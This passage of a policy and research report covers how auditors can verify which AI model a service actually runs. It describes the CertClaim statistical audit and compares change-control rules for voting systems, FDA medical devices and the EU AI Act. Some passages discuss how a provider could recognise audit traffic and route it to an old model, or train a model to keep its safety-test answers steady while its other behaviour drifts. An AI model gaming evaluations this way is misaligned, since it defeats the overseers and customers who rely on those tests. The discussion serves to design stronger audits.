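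Next, the auditor gives similar new tasks to the suspect service and compares its scores with those of each configuration separately. The software pools the service's scores with those recorded for the configuration, splits them at random into two groups 1,999 times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. If that happens 19 times, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or 1 percent. A low p-value means the configuration poorly explains the service's scores.

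CertClaim rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration on the list fails its test. An honest provider is using one of those configurations, and the test for that one wrongly fails at most 5 percent of the time, so CertClaim rejects an honest provider's claim at most 5 percent of the time.

When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default configuration alone, they wrongly flagged 68.6 percent of honest audits for Qwen3.5-27B. Using all nine configurations on the list reduced this to 1.4 percent. For the seven other models, the rate ranged from 5.6 to 86.8 percent with the default alone and from 0 to 7.1 percent with the full list. The 7.1 percent was six of 84 audits, so chance could explain why it exceeded 5 percent.

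Collecting more evidence makes the narrow comparison worse. With four times as many tasks, the average rate of false accusations against the default rose from 23.7 to 37.0 percent for the open-weight models. A service with reasoning turned off does behave differently from the default, so a larger sample makes the auditor more certain of a difference that has nothing to do with whether the provider is honest.

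### Why one tolerance is not enough

A simpler solution would be to keep the default as the only reference and allow a wider margin around it. Lu and colleagues tried this with the most favourable margin, the smallest that would let all nine honest configurations pass. They then tested three altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B: a four-bit version, a version edited in a way meant to preserve its behaviour, and a version edited so that it no longer refused harmful requests.

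The margin detected none of the three, and across all the substitute models it detected the substitution in only 26.3 percent of audits. In three of the authorized configurations, an honest service was typically 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, on a scale that allows for ordinary variation, while the altered models were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. Any margin wide enough to accept the honest services therefore accepted the altered models too.

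This result also shows that the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. Turning off reasoning changed the agent's behaviour on coding tasks much more than removing its refusals did. But someone relying on a safety evaluation would care most about the refusals, which ordinary coding tasks hardly test.

### One configuration for all the evidence

CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence because none of them catches every substitute. This creates a loophole if each kind can choose the configuration that suits it best. Suppose there are two configurations, X and Y, and two kinds of evidence, with these made-up p-values:

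| Configuration | Behaviour on coding tasks | Answers to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Y | 0.002 | 0.30 |

If the auditor judges each kind of evidence separately, the service passes, because configuration X explains its coding behaviour and configuration Y explains its answers to the prompts. But an honest service would use either X or Y throughout, and neither explains both results.

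CertClaim therefore combines the evidence for each configuration before comparing configurations. It takes the lowest p-value in each row and multiplies it by the number of tests, which is two here, because running more tests gives more chances of a low value by luck. X gets 0.002 and Y gets 0.004, both below 0.05, so both configurations fail and CertClaim rejects the claim. LVS is similarly strict, since it has to find one pairing of nets that works for the whole circuit.

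The rule helped most against providers that disguised a substitute by using authorized settings. When Lu and colleagues ran the four-bit Qwen model this way, CertClaim detected it every time. They detected it only two thirds of the time when they chose a configuration separately for each kind of evidence.

The tests of CertClaim covered claims about eight models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. CertClaim detected 97 percent of substitutes on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It mainly failed to detect blends, which are made by averaging the weights of two related models. When blends of the coding model Devstral and its predecessor contained 25 percent or less of the predecessor, the additional prompts alone caught at most 8.3 percent of them, even when the auditor used four times as many prompts.

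Some of these misses are unavoidable. Lu and colleagues prove that no test that limits false accusations can reliably detect a substitute that behaves almost exactly like an authorized configuration. Each configuration added to the list can therefore make cheating easier, because a substitute needs to resemble only one of them to escape detection.

Intermittent faults are also hard to detect. When the researchers sent 30 percent of the calls for GPT-5.6 Sol to a smaller model, CertClaim detected the substitution only half the time. They also prove that if a small share of calls goes to the wrong model at random, no method's detection rate can exceed the chance that the audit includes at least one such call, plus the permitted rate of false accusations. At 0.8 percent, the initial rate of Anthropic's misrouting, an audit of 100 calls has a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including a misrouted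 call. With 5 percent false accusations allowed, no method could detect the problem more than 60 percent of the time. Anthropic's fault would have been even harder to find from one account, because the misrouted requests were concentrated among certain users.

### Who decides what belongs on the list

Lu and colleagues compiled their lists from public information, such as model cards and the options in each company's API, but they had to decide some cases themselves. Qwen publishes both an eight-bit and a four-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, and the researchers authorized the eight-bit version but counted the four-bit one as a substitute. A customer paying for the full model might well agree, but this was a decision about what the name should cover, and another auditor could reasonably authorize the four-bit version too.

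The list also depends on what the certificate is for. CertClaim helps customers check that they are getting the model they paid for, and a provider that turns reasoning off can honestly say that they are. But an evaluator's scores may not apply to that service if they came from tests with reasoning on. A certificate for an evaluation should therefore list only configurations that the evaluator tested or to which the results have been shown to apply. That would make the list shorter and the certificate stronger, but each new configuration would need more testing.

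A list of authorized settings can also leave out harmless ones. Lu and colleagues ran a few services with benign but unauthorized changes, such as an unusual temperature, and excluded them from the published scores. An auditor who rejected such a service for using an unlisted setting would be wrong to conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

### The missing reference for closed models

CertClaim needs a trustworthy example of the claimed model. For an open-weight model, auditors can download the checkpoint and run it themselves. If the checkpoint's hash matches the one in an evaluation report, they can connect the public service to the evaluated model.

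For a closed model, the auditor has to use the developer's service as the reference. Comparing a reseller's service against it can show whether both serve the same model, but not whether the developer still serves the checkpoint that evaluators tested. If OpenAI replaced a model after its evaluation, the new model would become the reference, and a reseller serving it would pass.

Lu and colleagues had even less direct access to the closed models in their own experiments, because they used a commercial gateway. They recorded the gateway's names for the models and acknowledge that only the gateway's version or routing records could show which checkpoints produced the responses.

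An evaluator with access before release could supply the missing reference by running CertClaim's tasks in each authorized configuration while testing the final snapshot, then keeping the results. Auditors could later compare the public service with those results without needing the weights, even if the developer had since changed its own service.

The evaluator would have to choose the tasks carefully, because a developer that recognized an audit could send it to the old model. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier identified at least 99.6 percent of the audits built from artificial coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary requests. When the audits instead used real problem reports from the same software projects as the ordinary requests, the classifier identified at most 1.1 percent of them, about the same as guessing.

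## When an approved product changes

Lu and colleagues had to decide for themselves which versions of Qwen3.5-27B to authorize. Public authorities have written rules for similar decisions about voting machines, medical devices and high-risk AI systems. These rules have to cover how to detect a change to a product and how to decide whether the change ends its approval. A hash helps detect a change, but someone still has to judge whether the change matters, or write a rule for judging it.

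### The trusted build of a voting system

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies the machines and software that election offices use to mark, scan and count ballots. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, though some states rely on the certificate. The rules are in the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*. The agency was still using this version in January 2026, when it issued *EOL Certification Review* (2026), a notice on retired systems.

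An independent laboratory tests each voting system against federal guidelines. The manufacturer pays for the tests, but the EAC's manual for these laboratories, *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), forbids payments that depend on the result. It also bars manufacturers from taking part in any test that counts toward certification.

The laboratory compiles the manufacturer's source code itself, in a secure environment, and hashes the resulting files. This is called the trusted build, and its hashes become the reference for checking every machine later. An AI evaluator could do something similar by quantizing a checkpoint and assembling the serving software itself, then giving the provider the hashes of the result.

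Before the EAC grants a certificate, the laboratory deposits the source code, compiler settings, build scripts, finished programs and hashes in a repository. It also hands over the storage drive or virtual machine it used for the build. Another laboratory could then repeat the build years later, which is useful because voting systems often stay in service for more than a decade.

The certificate names the laboratory and the versions of the system and the guidelines. It also lists the configurations that the manufacturer may describe as certified. Any change that the EAC has not authorized voids the certificate, and the user's manual must warn election offices of this.

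### Minor changes and modifications

The EAC treats a change as minor only if it does not alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. A change with "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect performance or compliance never qualifies. A minor software change should also affect only one component, leave the vote-counting logic unchanged, and take the laboratory less than about 100 hours to review.

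The manufacturer first explains why it considers a change minor. The laboratory then makes its own judgement. If it agrees, it sends the EAC its reasons, along with a new trusted build and new hashes for the software that changed. The EAC makes the final decision, and the manufacturer has to wait for written approval before installing anything. An AI developer that edits its system prompt usually makes all three decisions itself.

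If the laboratory or the EAC disagrees with the manufacturer, the change becomes a modification. The laboratory then tests the changed parts, retests any parts the change could affect, and checks that the system still works as a whole.

According to the EAC's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019), the agency had used the minor-change procedure mainly for hardware, because a software change often requires a new version and build. The procedure can also apply to documents. In November 2025, the EAC approved a change to a manufacturer's instructions for checking hashes by hand, with no change to the software.

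A modified system gets a new certification number and a new version name, but a system with a minor change keeps both. Two machines with the same certification number can therefore run different approved software, and an official needs the hashes to tell them apart. The same software can also have different certification numbers, because an unchanged system gets a new number if its manufacturer has it tested against newer guidelines, though it may keep its name.

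Manufacturers sometimes need a modification too close to an election for the laboratory to finish testing it. The manufacturer and the state's chief election official can then request an emergency waiver, but they must do so at least five days before the vote. The laboratory tests as much as it can before the election, and the modification must still go through testing afterward. Planned revisions to the certification manual, listed in an attachment to the EAC's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), would remove the time limits on these requests.

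A laboratory can also reuse earlier test results, with the EAC's written approval. It has to show that the component is "demonstrably identical" to the one it tested before, that the requirements are the same, and that the old test methods are equivalent to current ones. It still repeats some tests on the whole system. METR's results for an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 would not meet this standard if Anthropic later released different weights. Tests of a misuse filter might meet it if the provider used exactly the same filter with a new model, but someone would still have to test the two together.

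### A hash check in Arizona

On 29 and 30 September 2025, election staff in Cochise County, Arizona, checked the software on 35 devices while EAC specialists watched. They copied the software from the scanners and ballot-marking devices onto USB drives, hashed it on a separate laptop, and compared the results with the trusted hashes. They also checked the workstation that manages elections. The EAC's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) says that all the hashes matched. The manufacturer, ES&S, had written the procedure and trained the staff, but its employees did not handle the machines.

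The county checked all 27 of its scanners but only seven randomly chosen ballot-marking devices. If one in ten of a large stock of devices had the wrong software, a random sample of seven would miss the problem about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷).

The staff also tested whether the machines counted correctly by scanning ballots whose correct totals they knew, including blank ballots and ones with too many votes. The machines' totals matched exactly. An AI evaluator could likewise combine a hash check with a few test questions, but most questions about a model's behaviour don't have an answer as definite as a vote total.

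### How often anyone checks

The EAC can review machines in use only if state or local officials invite it or give permission. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 48 requests for hash checks in the fiscal year, from nine states, 30 counties and two townships, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 54 for the year before. Few counties use this service each year, since the United States has more than 3,000.

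Visits are even rarer. During 2025, the EAC published reports on visits to Hawaii; Douglas County, Nebraska; and Delaware County, Pennsylvania. It was preparing reports on four more, including the visit to Cochise County. In Delaware County, the team checked all the central counting equipment and a 5 percent sample of other equipment (EAC, 2025).

These figures exclude checks that states and counties carry out. Utah, for example, requires election officers to compare their software with the EAC's hashes when they install it and at least every two years afterwards. Before each election they must also check the firmware's version number, which is quicker but provides weaker evidence, because altered firmware can display the right number.

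The EAC reports that every system in its field reviews contained the certified software. However, election officials had agreed to these reviews, and officials who knew of a problem might be less likely to agree. The EAC also inspects factories, which it can do without an invitation from election officials. The EAC's *Quality Monitoring Program* (2025) lists three system versions that the agency has formally investigated. An investigation can lead to decertification, though the manufacturer first gets a chance to fix the problem.

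A wrong result can also come from the checking tool itself. Texas officials learned that a tool from ES&S could report a match even when it had compared nothing, according to Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*. Efabless's precheck avoided this mistake by counting a missing results file as a failure. According to Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, ES&S also told its technicians to record "golden" hashes from the first installation and compare later hashes with them. If a technician installed the wrong software at the start, every later check would pass.

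Princeton CITP also points out that an attacker who alters a machine's software can make it report a false hash. Hashing the software on a separate laptop helps only if the laptop receives a true copy. If the machine's own software makes the copy, an altered machine could supply a copy of the approved software instead. Attestation by the machine's processor would reduce this risk.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

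The EAC reviews each change when the manufacturer proposes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also authorize changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its AI software several times a year might need one each time.

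In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. If the manufacturer later makes a change that follows the plan, it doesn't need to submit another application. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

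Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In the description of modifications, the company might say it will retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. A general promise to improve the model would be too vague, because the FDA wants changes specific enough to test. The company also has to say whether every hospital will get the same update and whether updates will be automatic.

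The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results a new version has to achieve. For instance, the company might require a new version to detect at least 92 percent of bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 8 percent of healthy scans. If a retrained version detects 94 percent but raises false alarms on 10 percent, the company can't release it under the plan, even if someone decides after seeing the results that the extra detections make up for the false alarms.

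In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together, because several changes that each look harmless can add up to a large one.

A plan has to keep the device within its intended use. If the company wanted its software to find tumours as well, it would need to apply again.

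This approach suits a product with a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, since people use it for thousands of purposes and a change that helps with one may harm another. The plan also gives a hospital no way to confirm that the installed version is the one that passed the tests, so the hospital has to rely on the version number and the manufacturer's records.

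### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has different rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The provider of a high-risk system has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, and a new one after any "substantial modification".

Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a provider's hiring software ranks applicants for office jobs. Using it to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose, so that would be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it, whereas a new button colour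 would not.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation for the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but many providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a regulator may never have reviewed the planned changes.

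The Act's definitions have applied since February 2025, but this one has little effect until the high-risk requirements apply. Under the original Act, most of those requirements apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a provider must follow the high-risk rules in December 2026 depends on whether the postponement is adopted.

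The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains how to meet these duties. A signatory must update its safety report on one of the most capable models if it has good reason to think that a change has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools, and more computation for each answer. For a planned change, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

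Abraham and Bucknall criticize these frameworks for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without saying clearly how large a change has to be. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do set one numerical threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

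For a model trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is about 3.3×10²⁴. A fine-tune that used 10²¹ operations would be more than 3,000 times below it. Yet a small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals. The threshold helps decide which company has legal duties, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### Triggers based on behaviour

As an alternative, Abraham and Bucknall propose linking each duty to a more specific trigger:

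| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A large enough shift in answers to a large set of prompts, such as how often the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
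| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer, or the computation allowed for each answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and do not try to settle which behaviours matter most. Someone would also have to decide how many prompts to use. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests before an update and 93 percent afterwards. With 200 fresh prompts for each version, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the drop. With 10,000 prompts each, the standard error is 0.34 points and the drop is almost certainly real. Even then, whether a two-point drop is acceptable depends on what the requests are and how much harm the answers could do.

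Comparing each update only with the version before it can also miss cumulative changes. If a provider releases ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by half a point, none of them would cross a two-point threshold, but together they would lower the rate by five points. Comparing each update with the version that evaluators tested would reveal this drop. So would asking about the combined effect of all changes, as the FDA does.

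A more serious objection is that a developer who knows which prompts are in the safety test could train the model to keep its answers to those prompts steady while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and suggest rotating the benchmarks or letting qualified outsiders use private prompts, but they expect this only to reduce it. Luck and colleagues' remedy of drawing the questions only after the developer has fixed the weights would also help.

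Outsiders also need permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or auditing. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, notify the provider, and have no commercial aim.

Providers would probably object that formal rules for changes are costly and limit their freedom to update models. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have such rules. Those industries show that the rules can coexist with new technology, but a provider that edits its filters every few days could not wait weeks for each approval.

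### Four changes under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to four common changes to an AI model. The EAC's rules don't cover AI, so the EAC column treats the model as if it were a certified voting system. The FDA's rules apply only if the model is part of a medical device. The Code of Practice column assumes that a signatory is changing one of its most capable models.

| Change | EAC rules, by analogy | FDA | EU Code of Practice | Abraham and Bucknall |
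|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Minor if it can't affect performance, otherwise a modification | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | Report update if it undermines the case for accepting the risks | Disclosure |
| 4-bit conversion | Modification | A plan could cover it, with limits on lost accuracy | Report update if it undermines that case | No duty unless test results cross a threshold |
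| Small safety fine-tune | Modification | A plan could cover it, with set data and tests | Report update if it undermines that case | Full evaluation if refusals change significantly |
| New round of reinforcement learning | Modification | Hard to plan for, so probably a new submission | Report update before release if it undermines that case | Full evaluation if capabilities shift enough |

The table omits the EU's high-risk rule because the rule works the same way for all four changes. It applies only if the model is part of a high-risk system. The provider then needs a new assessment when a change was unplanned and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

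Hashing the system prompt separately from the weights reveals any edit to the prompt. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would require disclosure whether the provider corrected a comma or deleted every safety instruction. This makes the rule easy to apply, but readers of the log would have to work out which edits matter. The EAC's rules would separate minor edits from significant ones, but even a corrected comma would need a laboratory review.

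Abraham and Bucknall's proposal has a gap that would let a provider convert a model to four bits without telling anyone, as long as the test results stayed within the thresholds. They count quantization among the changes providers make to deployed models, but their component trigger does not list it. Adding numerical format to the list would fix this.

A hosting company, rather than the developer, may also do the conversion. This would take far too little computation to make the host the model's provider under the Commission's threshold, and the developer might not know about the change. A medical device company that relied on the host would still be responsible for its device, so it would need a contract that prohibited such changes or a way to detect them.

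A fine-tune meant to make a model safer should still need approval, even if its developer may feel otherwise, because it can have harmful side effects. For example, training a model to refuse questions about explosives could also make it refuse a student's chemistry questions. The EAC's rules make no exception for changes made with good intentions, and an evaluator would have to test for harmful side effects as well as the intended improvement.

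Delay can also do harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within four days, whereas 100 hours of laboratory review would take one person two and a half working weeks. A developer that has to fix a dangerous fault quickly would need something like the EAC's emergency waiver. Returning to an earlier snapshot should be easier to approve, since evaluators have already tested it and its hash can show that it is unchanged.

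Another round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can give the model new abilities, so all of these rules could require new tests. It is hard to know what to test, because repeating the old evaluation can show that a known capability has grown but can miss a new one that the evaluation doesn't cover. An FDA plan would have the same weakness, because the manufacturer has to choose the tests before it knows what the training will do.

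### Changes that nobody planned

In all four examples, the provider knows it is making a change. The FDA's plans and the EU's rules largely depend on this, because the company has to recognize a change, classify it and keep records. Neither requires the company to publish a hash that customers can compare with the product they use. The EAC's program does give election officials such a hash, so they can find a change that the manufacturer has not reported or doesn't know about.

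A hash check still misses some faults, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. Nobody had proposed a change that would make the answers worse, so a regulator would also have had no change to classify.

The EAC deals with such cases by collecting fault reports. Manufacturers must report malfunctions within 15 business days, and the planned revision of the manual would shorten this to two days. Election officials can also report problems, and the EAC passes credible reports on to other places that use similar machines. AI providers could likewise pass credible reports on to the companies that build products on their models.
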